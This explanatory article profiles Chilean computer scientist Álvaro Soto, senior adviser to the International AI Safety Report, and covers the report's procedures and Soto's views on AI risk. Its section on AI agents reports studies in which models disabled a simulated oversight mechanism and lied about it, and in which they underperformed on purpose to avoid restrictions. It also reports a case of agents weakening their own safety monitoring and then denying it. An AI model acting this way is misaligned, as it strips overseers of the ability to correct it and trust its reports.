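# Álvaro Soto as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

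## Who Álvaro Soto is and what the report is

Álvaro Soto is a Chilean computer scientist who directs Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and teaches at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago. Soto is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a series in which scientists from many countries summarize research on the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Soto has appeared in its lists of contributors since the first publication in May 2024. The lists include each adviser's title and affiliation, but not what each adviser did.

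### Robotics, computer vision and a company

Soto's profile on the site of Chile's national research agency (ANID), *Alvaro Marcelo Soto Arriaza*, lists an engineering degree from the Católica in 1993, a master's in computer science from Louisiana State University in 1996 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Soto has worked at the Católica since then and is now an associate professor in its computer science department.

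Soto's doctoral thesis, *A Probabilistic Approach for the Adaptive Integration of Multiple Visual Cues* (2002), was about machine vision. A program that tracks a moving object by colour alone can lose it when the light changes. Soto's system ran several visual algorithms in parallel, using properties such as colour, depth, motion and shape, and each algorithm adapted to its own level of uncertainty. The system combined their results using Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It held its estimate as a "particle filter", roughly a set of guesses about where the object is. With each new image, the program moves the guesses and gives more weight to those that fit. Soto added methods for automatically adjusting the number of guesses and finding a suitable way to move them. In simulations and in real trials on a mobile platform, the system compared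 well with the best trackers of the time.

Much of his later work applies machine learning to practical problems. ANID lists 38 articles and 29 conference papers, many of them on indoor robot navigation or on recognising faces, scenes and human actions in images. Others deal with fish bones in X-ray images, the visual grading of corn tortillas, wine fermentations that go wrong and rare objects in astronomical data. Some papers cover continual learning (teaching a network new tasks without it forgetting old ones) and generating reports from medical images.

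None of these titles mentions AI safety or alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its developers intend or in accordance with human values. The closest are a survey on explainability in medical imaging and a paper on explaining a model's answers to questions about pictures. Titles are a rough guide, but these suggest that Soto joined the report as a machine learning researcher with a long record of applied work rather than as a specialist in AI risk.

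Soto also co-founded Zippedi, which makes robots that check supermarket shelves for wrong price labels and misplaced products. Zippedi won an Avonni prize, a Chilean national award for innovation, for the robots in 2018. TICAL's *Álvaro Soto* (2025), a speaker's biography from a Latin American conference on research networks, lists Zippedi operations in Chile, Colombia, the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan.

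Álvaro Soto and Martín Soto of the UK AI Security Institute are different people. They are easy to confuse here because the institute houses part of the report's secretariat.

### What CENIA does

Soto has directed CENIA, an independent non-profit corporation, since 2021. The centre grew out of the national AI policy that Chile adopted that year, according to *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published by RedCLARA, the region's association of academic networks. The research agency's December 2024 fact sheet on CENIA lists four sponsoring universities, including the Católica, and a staff of more than 150 professionals across the country.

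The centre does research, transfers technology to companies and public bodies, and teaches the public about AI. Its five lines of research, as CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) sets them out, are:

- deep learning for vision and language
- neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logical rules
- AI modelled on the brain
- machine learning informed by physics
- human-centred AI

In 2024 CENIA's researchers published 94 indexed papers against a target of 44. They worked on early detection of forest fires and on a translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, two of Chile's indigenous languages. The technology transfer team took part in 21 projects with companies and brought in about $644,000. CENIA also produces a regional index of AI development, the ILIA, and leads work on LATAM-GPT, a language model for Latin America.

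In its annual report, CENIA commits to the ethical, fair and inclusive use of AI, but none of its research lines is devoted to the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). CENIA is a national research centre with a strong applied side, whereas governments and companies know the UK institute mainly for its work on the safety and security of advanced models. Soto's advisory role therefore doesn't obviously follow from CENIA's programme.

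### Where the report came from

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries there, along with representatives of the European Union and the United Nations, backed a shared scientific account of the risks of frontier AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat. According to the government's page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), this arrangement is meant to last until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the report.

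The report is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. Bengio acknowledges this in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post on the first publication. Like the panel's assessments, the report is a synthesis, in which contributors gather and weigh existing studies and note where researchers disagree or evidence is missing. They recommend no policy, and Bengio notes that this was part of the request.

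Bengio and the writers have had full discretion over the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by some 30 countries and by international organisations, advises the chair on content. Soto does not hold Chile's seat on the panel. Chile's nominee in the 2024 and January 2025 publications was Raquel Pezoa Rivera of the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María.

The subject throughout is general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The writers ask what this kind of AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist for reducing them. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sorted the risks under three heads:

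- **Malicious use** covers fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- **Malfunctions** run from unreliable answers and bias to loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain.
- **Systemic risks** arise from wide adoption. They include effects on jobs, the concentration of AI research and development in a few countries, dependence on a few suppliers, and harm to the environment, privacy and copyright.

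The report is a large effort to synthesize research without making recommendations. The case for this approach rests on what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full report, call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. Officials still have to make that choice, but they can use the report to see how much researchers know about each risk when they decide.

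### Five publications in under two years

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Bengio (2024) counts 75 contributing experts and presents the report as a first attempt that had surely missed some evidence and perspectives. It already covered capabilities, risks and technical remedies, and had a separate section for differing views.

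The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, under the shorter title the series has kept. According to its text, 96 experts worked on it, a figure rounded up to 100 on the British government's page. The writers added a discussion of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also reorganised the material for policymakers and highlighted gaps in the evidence. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released test results for its o3 model that were well above earlier ones in programming and scientific reasoning, so Bengio added a note at the front explaining that the risk assessments predated these results.

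That experience helps explain why the next two publications were Key Updates, which are short reports issued between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) justify the format in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* by pointing out that important changes in the field can come within months or even weeks. The first update came out on 15 October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It focused on "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before they answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the best models had gone from under 5% correct in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The update also reported a small number of laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were under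 evaluation and misled the evaluators.

The second Key Update, which focused on safeguards, came out on 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found progress but also clear limits. Developers were layering several protections so that one could catch what another missed, and at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than double the earlier number. Even so, skilled attackers who had ten attempts at a model got past its safeguards about half the time.

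PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the second full report to 3 February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright largely to other assessments. The report instead gives more specific scenarios and forecasts for the years to 2030 and has new sections on human autonomy and on how societies can withstand harm from AI. The countries named in this edition still include Chile but not the United States, which had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2024 and January 2025.

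This appears to be the latest publication in the series that began at Bletchley, which is the one Soto's title refers to. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) concerns a July 2026 report by a separate institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. The panel has a broader remit that includes opportunities, human rights and culture. The scope of the February report had been narrowed partly so that the two efforts would complement each other.

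### Soto among the senior advisers

All five publications list Soto as a senior adviser. The group had 26 members in the interim report, 32 in the first full report, 23 in both Key Updates and 24 in February 2026. Ten of the original 26 were no longer listed by October 2025. The other 16 appear in all five lists, including Soto and Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, the only other adviser with a Latin American affiliation in any of the lists.

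Bengio wrote that the first group had "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member from the start, and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, who joined for the first full report, have both publicly warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, another of the sixteen, has argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who also joined in January 2025, has doubted that AI will bring large economic gains in the near term. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is a theoretical computer scientist, Alondra Nelson a sociologist, and Marietje Schaake a former member of the European Parliament. Soto's membership is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about AI risk.

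The publications always list Soto under the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, although Soto was already running CENIA when the interim report came out. Lack of room can't fully explain this, because the same lists give some other advisers two or more institutions. Helen Margetts, for example, appears in 2024 under both the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. Most likely, Soto advises as an individual academic and CENIA as an organisation has no part in the report. But this is only an inference from the listed affiliation, and the publications give no reason for the choice.

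## What a senior adviser does and how the report treats disagreement

The contributor lists name Soto as a senior adviser but don't describe the role. The closest description is in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. Under these rules, the chair appoints a group of senior experts to give the writing group "direction, advice, and support". The advisers share credit with the writers as contributors. The rules contain almost nothing else about advisers. They don't set a minimum number of meetings, require advisers to read every chapter or give them a vote on the text.

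### Who drafts, who advises and who decides

The 2024 rules divide the work among four roles.

| Role | Who makes the appointment | Task | Formal say in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government | Oversees the report from beginning to end | Decides on scope, writers and final wording |
| Writing group | The chair | Drafts the text | None in the rules |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Give the writers direction, advice and support | None in the rules |
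| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | Comments on drafts and advises the chair | Members can ask for a differing view to appear in the report |

A secretariat handles the administration. It convenes the panel, collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow.

Senior advisers cannot instruct the writers, though the word "direction" could suggest that they can. Bengio, as chair, makes the final decision on everything that matters, down to the wording, so an adviser can influence the text only by persuading him or the writers.

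Advisers seem to serve as individuals, which fits how the lists give Soto's affiliation. In the interim report, Bengio adds notes to two advisers' names, which separate their advice from their new employers. Paul Christiano advised before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung advised before joining Meta.

### Soto did not represent Chile

In July 2025, when the British government updated its list of the panel members who advise Bengio, Raquel Pezoa Rivera still held Chile's seat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits Pezoa as a panel member and Soto, also Chilean, as a senior adviser. By then 29 nations had a nominee on the panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

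In Brazil, the science ministry invited André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, to fill such a seat, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). Pezoa has the same role as Carvalho, and Soto has the same role as Teresa Ludermir, the Brazilian senior adviser.

The British government also expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The rules include no such expectation for senior advisers, so Soto had no duty to promote the report in Chile, nor a mandate to represent the country in it.

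### From first draft to final text

Bengio and colleagues describe how a draft became the 2026 edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote the sections, led by the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
3. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
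4. The writers, the chapter leads, the lead writers and the chair considered the comments and made changes where they thought them appropriate.

In this account, the senior advisers reviewed a nearly complete text. They were not the only reviewers, as the acknowledgements also list 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann had the similar title of "Adviser to the Chair", but they did a separate job in the planning phase from February to July 2025.

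Senior advisers probably had more influence in 2024. The interim report took about six months, and Bengio limited input to the writing group, the senior advisers and specialists on particular sections, including a few civil society organisations. He excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The panel helped shape the scope at the start and later commented on the full draft. With so few other reviewers, the 26 advisers made up a large share of the people who could affect the text. Industry and civil society reviewers joined for the January 2025 edition.

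It isn't entirely clear which rules applied in 2026. The government wrote the rules on roles and disputes only for the first two publications, the interim report and the full report of January 2025, and called for a review before any others. No revised version seems to be public. The government's page on the panel that advises Bengio mentions the second full report as forthcoming and still describes the same principles and procedures. The page's change log, which runs to July 2025, records only a new list of members. The old rules most likely stayed in use by default. For the 2026 edition, though, the description by Bengio and colleagues is better evidence than a document written two years earlier for other publications.

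### Who can put a disagreement on record

The 2024 rules include a procedure for disputes among panel members. Bengio and the secretariat first try to get the members to agree on the content. If meetings don't produce agreement, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules gave senior advisers no way to record an objection in the report itself. An adviser who lost an argument over a paragraph could complain in private, speak to the press or resign.

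Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was the only panel member to use the procedure in the interim report, and wrote both notes in its "Differing views" section. In the first, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was too negative. The report acknowledges that the future of AI is open, but Seoighe feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

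In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and the regulatory approaches that could reduce the harm. Seoighe also called it a significant omission that the report lacked material on human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are built and released.

These complaints are about tone and coverage, and neither disputes a scientific finding. The series later moved further from what Seoighe had asked for on human rights. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope and left human rights, fairness and accountability mainly to other assessments.

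The contents pages of the two full reports list no section of differing views. This is weak evidence that panel members agreed, since they may have settled their objections in meetings or decided not to air them. It is not evidence about the senior advisers' views, which such a section would not have included.

### What contributors say about the work

Few of the people involved have described their work, and the writers' contributions are much easier to trace than the advisers'. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, led the section on open AI models, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). The section drew on a workshop Princeton held in September 2023.

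Kapoor used it to argue that the danger of an open model should be judged by its "marginal risk", or what it adds to the means people already have. The example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that a language model could help malicious users create a biological weapon. Kapoor pointed out that all the information was also on Wikipedia. A writer could thus bring a particular line of argument into the report. Ali also names two Princeton advisers, Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, but doesn't describe what either did.

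The same gap appears elsewhere. The University of Cambridge credits its doctoral student Tiancheng Hu with co-writing the 2026 section on current capabilities. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that Maksym Andriushchenko, as a chapter lead, oversaw the sections on what AI can do now and may do later. It reports only that his colleague Bernhard Schölkopf was a senior adviser in 2025 and returned in 2026.

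Carvalho comes closest to describing the advisers' tasks. He told Jornal da USP that panel members regularly reviewed drafts and had to suggest changes and additions. A committee of senior experts then made sure the text was technically accurate, while a committee of editors took charge of the final wording. A broader review for coherence followed.

If "the experts" means the senior advisers, their job was mostly to check that edition. But Carvalho was describing the group as an outsider. The order of events is also a little doubtful, because the rules already provided for both writers and senior advisers before the interim report. The article only names Ludermir, who was in the group and could have described it firsthand.

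Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser since 2024, spoke about the project at a public discussion on 20 February 2026. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Nelson credits Bengio's team with building "a new institution" for making evidence-based claims about a very uncertain subject. One reason Nelson gave for staying is that the report covers a broad set of risks, including the loss of human autonomy and strains on democracy, as well as catastrophes. Nelson explains why she finds the project worthwhile but doesn't describe reading or changing drafts, so even the best first-hand source gives little sense of an adviser's daily work.

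None of this establishes what Soto himself did. The advisers differ in field and seniority, the work asked of them changed between editions, and one may have sent pages of comments while another sent a few lines.

### What the report means by consensus

The 2024 rules use "consensus" in two ways. In the procedure for disputes, it means agreement among panel members about the text, while in the statement of principles it means agreement among experts in the field, including those not involved in the report. Writers are to state clearly where that wider agreement exists and, where it doesn't, to explain where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. The government limited the rules on roles and disputes to the first two publications, but did not limit these principles in the same way.

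Scientific consensus in this sense already exists in the writers' field, and they only have to report it. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that most experts expect AI to keep improving. That agreement covers the direction of progress but not its speed, and the writers consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

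One disagreement in the same edition is over how AI will affect jobs. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could sharply reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues present both positions without choosing between them.

The instruction to explain why experts disagree is perhaps the more useful half of the principle. In the interim report, Bengio traces many disagreements over the gravest risks to differing expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well those measures will work, and how fast AI will advance. Two researchers could therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about the danger. Kapoor told Ali that even a map of the disagreements is helpful because they tend to occur where more research is needed.

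A weakness of the method is that its rules set no threshold for consensus and require no vote or survey, so the writers, and finally the chair, must judge when "most experts" agree. The rules also allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but they must be of high quality.

At the February 2026 discussion, Bengio argued that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are sure of, and that because everyone has biases, it takes several people to catch one another's unsupported claims. Digital Watch has the full remarks. On this view, a large and varied set of advisers makes sense because people who disagree are more likely to notice each other's overstatements. It also means a member can be useful to the group while disputing much of what the others believe.

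### Does advising imply agreement?

Readers may infer from Soto's advisory role that he agrees with the report. In academic publishing, people who put their names to a paper normally take responsibility for its contents, and the Católica's engineering faculty lists the 2025 report in its publications catalogue, with Bengio and Soto among the authors.

In the interim report and again in January 2025, Bengio states that the text does not represent the views of the chair or of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". The 2026 disclaimer is softer, stating that the text does not "necessarily" represent those views. The change makes sense, since it was odd to deny that the report represented the views of the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Under the new wording, an adviser may well agree with the text, but readers can't assume so.

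In both the interim report and the first full report, contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Senior advisers have no formal way to dissent, so the lack of a recorded objection from Soto doesn't mean he agreed.

An adviser's views can be known only from the adviser's own words. In Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), Susan Leavy of University College Dublin says her main lesson from the report is that capabilities are growing fast while the effects of handing mental work and social life to AI remain poorly understood. Nelson went beyond the report, which makes no policy recommendations, and called for guardrails and regulation as the next step. Both were senior advisers to the same edition and were speaking for themselves.

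No comparable statement by Soto has been found in Spanish or English, either on his advisory work or on scientific consensus about AI. His title as senior adviser is therefore the only evidence that he agrees with the report, and there is even less evidence that he has undisclosed reservations.

Soto appears in all five lists, which suggests that he was willing to stay with the project. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the contributors as a group believe people need constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI to gain its benefits and reduce its risks. Narayanan and Hinton, who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, could both accept that.

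## Soto's public views on AI risk

Soto has made only a few short public statements about AI risk, mostly in interviews and opinion columns as CENIA's director. In them he treats AI as a tool and worries mainly about misuse, jobs and who will share in the benefits. In 2023, before the report existed, he also called alignment a great challenge for AI scientists. He has said little directly about loss of control.

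### The statements from 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chilean newspaper La Tercera asked several experts whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. According to a summary by CENIA, Soto said that films had shaped people's expectations and that technology of that level did not exist. When asked if technology would ever surpass human beings, he didn't predict it or rule it out, but gave two reasons to be careful. He said that AI should be widely accessible and not "something for a few", and that the public needs training because people can use AI maliciously.

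Soto wrote two opinion columns after the release of ChatGPT. *IA will not replace teachers*, probably from early 2023, responded to a study by three American universities of the 20 jobs most threatened by new technology, three quarters of which were teaching jobs. Soto argued that AI would make teachers more necessary, because they prepare the people who will have to manage its good and bad effects. He accepted that AI brings risks and compared it to the smartphone. Few people would call instant connectivity bad, he wrote, even though excessive smartphone use, especially by children, is a growing public health problem.

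Soto's most substantial statement on AI risk is the other column, *The revolution of artificial intelligence*, from May 2023. In it he complained that 99.9% of his recent interviews about ChatGPT had been about whether machines would replace people or have feelings, or whether "that letter" meant the end of AI. He almost certainly meant the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio and Russell signed the letter, and Soto was advising Bengio a year later.

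Most of the column is about benefits. Soto expected AI assistants to change workplaces and schools and to speed up scientific discovery. He turned to ethics only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that systems like ChatGPT handle knowledge very well but can't tell right from wrong or danger from safety. He said scientists should understand these systems in depth and align them with human values, and the authorities should regulate their negative effects.

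Soto next discussed AI risk at some length in RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), an interview ahead of a conference in Costa Rica that November. The interviewer remarked that some people still opposed AI. Soto replied that their concerns were legitimate, that a disruptive technology can do harm if people manage it badly, and that "we must keep technology under control". He named disruption of the labour market as one of his main concerns and called today's AI systems "cognitive tractors".

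On 24 December 2025 Soto appeared on *Exponencial*, a series by the Chilean broadcaster TVN with CENIA as editorial partner. The headline of TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* quotes him as saying that using AI in a virtuous way is a challenge. He had defined virtuous AI to RedCLARA as AI that improves and empowers society and always serves people. The topics TVN lists are mostly CENIA's own projects and the region's needs for computing power and data, and transparency is the only one closely related to safety.

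The most recent interview appeared in the business newspaper Diario Financiero in June 2026, with the headline prediction that the world will change in the next five years. In *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA y fundador de Zippedi*, Silva (2026) reports that Soto expects household robots within five years, expects the effect on employment to differ from what companies promise, and does not rule out that machines will develop self-awareness. Silva's summary gives no reasons for these views.

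Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, also speaks to the press about AI risk, and his statements are easy to confuse with Soto's. In September 2026, Durán told La Tercera that AI is not a risk in itself and that the threat lies in irresponsible use (Ferraro, 2026, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*). Soto made a similar argument in a 2023 column, but Durán's interview is not evidence of what Soto thinks now.

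### The argument that AI is a tool

In the May 2023 column, Soto dismisses what he calls the "fatalistic scenario of us versus machines". His argument has three steps:

1. Applications such as ChatGPT are machines.
2. Machines are tools, and tools have always been at people's disposal.
3. The scenario of "us versus machines" is therefore far from reality.

Hardly anyone would dispute that ChatGPT is a machine. The second step is more doubtful because "tool" can mean either something people make for a purpose, which is true of every AI system, or something that does only what its user directs. Soto's conclusion depends on the stronger meaning. He supports it only by appealing to history, but most machines in history could not choose their own next step.

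The conclusion is also narrower than it looks. "Us versus machines" suggests two hostile sides, as in the films Soto mentioned in 2022, but a system with no hostility towards people could still pursue a badly specified goal in a way that nobody can stop. Soto could therefore be right that a war with machines is far-fetched even if loss of control is possible.

Soto calls finding new techniques to align AI systems with human values a "great challenge". In doing so, he accepts that these systems may behave in ways people don't want and that researchers don't yet know how to prevent it. This makes it harder to interpret his argument that AI systems are at people's disposal simply because they are machines. If that were so, scientists wouldn't need new techniques to align them.

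The two claims are consistent if Soto meant the tool argument partly as a goal. The end of the column supports this reading, because there he wants scientists and regulators to do their work so that the new tools are at the service of people, "as it should be". He had first presented human control as a fact about machines, but here he treats it as something people have to secure. If so, the tool argument gives no independent reason to think that control will last. That depends on the success of alignment work, and Bengio and colleagues still described alignment as an open scientific problem in 2026.

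### AI agents and the tool argument

Soto was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which produced text when a user typed a request. Since then, developers have built AI agents, which work out the steps toward a user's goal and carry them out on a computer with limited human oversight. These agents make it harder to defend the idea that a machine does only what its user directs.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still find its way around the game, but it had learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct,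 but no better at giving correct answers.

Other studies bear more directly on control. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Similar behaviour has since occurred outside such experiments. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it.

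None of this amounts to loss of control, for which Bengio and colleagues say a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting in which it could do serious damage. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. Models showed the worrying behaviours mainly in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Agents also lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

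The point about long tasks quickly became outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It found that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, which is too much work for the person handing it over to direct every step.

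Soto doesn't seem to have addressed agents in these terms, but his side has a good reply, which is that agents have only the powers people give them. Someone decides whether an agent can spend money, run code or reach a power grid, and Bengio and colleagues themselves treat such permissions as a major factor in the risk. When an agent misbehaves, the fault lies with those who built or deployed it, and talk of a struggle with machines could let them avoid responsibility. Arvind Narayanan, also a senior adviser, defends a fuller version of this position, in which AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control.

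Some alignment researchers are trying to build AI systems that fit Soto's description. They hope to separate the ability to predict from the ability to act, so that a system could answer questions and help oversee other AI systems without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to work on this.

The reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that competing companies have reasons to give agents more access and spend less on safeguards. Limits on permissions also help only if they remain in force, and in the OpenAI cases, agents weakened the monitoring they were under. The tool argument was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but for agents it is better understood as a standard that developers have to meet.

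### Jobs and "cognitive tractors"

Soto's early comments on automation and work were optimistic. In the 2022 interview he said that automation shows "more than a replacement, an empowerment", according to CENIA. His example was Zippedi's shelf-checking robots, which each travel about 1.2 kilometres a night and check some 20,000 products, more than any person could. The example favours his view because the robots do work that nobody was doing before, so they don't replace anyone.

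In the column on teachers, Soto claimed more generally that AI automates monotonous tasks and leaves people free for complex ones. He wrote that the challenge for humans is to make themselves valuable during another technological disruption.

In 2025, Soto told RedCLARA that tractors had replaced hoes and rakes and that a similar shift had begun in cognitive work. This example is less comfortable than the Zippedi robot because a tractor does work that many people were already doing. Soto expected AI to affect many cognitive tasks and said the key question was how to make the changes benefit society as a whole and not "just a select few".

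Bengio and colleagues gathered mixed evidence on AI and jobs for the 2026 report. One study estimates that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI can technically perform or assist with tasks in those jobs, so the estimate isn't a forecast of job losses. Research in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, and overall employment.

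Other studies found that since late 2022, employment had fallen for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew for older workers in them. In online freelance markets, demand fell for writing and translation and rose for machine learning programming and chatbot development.

These findings support Soto's concern about who benefits from AI. They suggest that AI first harms newcomers and people whose work it can easily replace. Bengio and colleagues add that current systems mainly help high-income workers in cognitive jobs. Soto's 2022 emphasis on empowerment fits experienced workers better than beginners.

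His distinction between monotonous and complex tasks is less well supported. Bengio and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A task that is hard for a person may therefore be easy to automate, and vice versa. Translation is a skilled job, and in the teachers column Soto himself saw "some logic" in the worry that better translation tools might threaten language teaching.

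The tractor comparison also leaves out the main question economists disagree on, whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. Farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors could look for work that tractors couldn't do. Those workers would have had far fewer options if tractors had done nearly everything more cheaply than people. Soto's question about sharing the benefits matters either way, but it becomes much more urgent if little paid work is left.

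According to Silva's summary of the 2026 interview, Soto thinks AI's effect on employment won't be the one companies promise. It is unclear which outcome he expects, because companies promise different things. Some say AI will make workers more productive without replacing them, while others say it will automate whole jobs. Soto could be warning of larger job losses than the first group admits or doubting the second group's claims.

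### Machine self-awareness

Soto's openness to machine self-awareness contrasts with an earlier message from his centre, CENIA. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot could think and feel. CENIA responded with an article headlined "Cenia researchers explain why a machine cannot be self-aware". The two researchers it quoted, Denis Parra and Marcelo Mendoza, were more careful than the headline. Parra said there was no evidence at the time that software could feel emotions such as sadness or fear. Mendoza said a machine might have a limited awareness for monitoring itself in a simple task, but human consciousness also involves building a story of one's own experience.

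Soto's remark is compatible with what both of them said, since a person can believe that no current machine is self-aware but that a future one might be. His remark is also much weaker than the view of Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, who said in October 2026 that AI is already conscious. Much of the scientific community disagrees with Hinton, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026).

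Soto's openness on this question is also not a sign that he has become more worried about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities by what a system does, without assuming that it is or is not conscious. A system could escape human control without having an inner life, and self-awareness would not necessarily make it dangerous.

### Whether Soto's views changed

Much of what Soto says has stayed the same. He wanted wide access to AI in 2022 and wanted everyone to share its benefits in 2025. He described AI as a tool in the service of people in 2023 and as a means to an end in 2025. The forecast of household robots also has a precedent in the May 2023 column, where Soto imagined reminding a "GPT-Robot" to do the dishes.

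Some apparent changes in Soto's views probably reflect differences in the questions he was asked. In 2023 he was tired of being asked about machines with feelings and machines that replace people, although he granted that some of these issues were relevant. When he called people's concerns legitimate in 2025, he was answering a broader remark about opposition to AI, and he then talked about bad management and jobs. He had not accepted the scenario he dismissed in 2023.

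Soto's emphasis did change on jobs, though. He had earlier stressed empowerment, but in the RedCLARA interview he called employment a main concern, raising the subject himself. AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime, which may be enough to explain the shift.

Soto's views on alignment are harder to trace over time. He called it a great challenge in 2023. In the RedCLARA interview, his closest reference to it is the remark about keeping technology under control, which could refer to technical research, regulation or both. He had been a senior adviser for more than a year by then but didn't mention the report, so there is no good basis for attributing any change in his views to his advisory work.

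## Latin America in the report and in Soto's case for regional AI

Soto argues that AI should benefit everyone, usually with Latin America in mind. Including the region in work on AI safety could mean giving its researchers a part in the assessment, studying the harms and languages that matter there, or giving it the people and computers to build and test AI. A region can do well on one of these and badly on another. Soto has argued at length for regional capacity, but he doesn't seem to have commented on Latin America's place in the International AI Safety Report.

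### Five contributors in every edition

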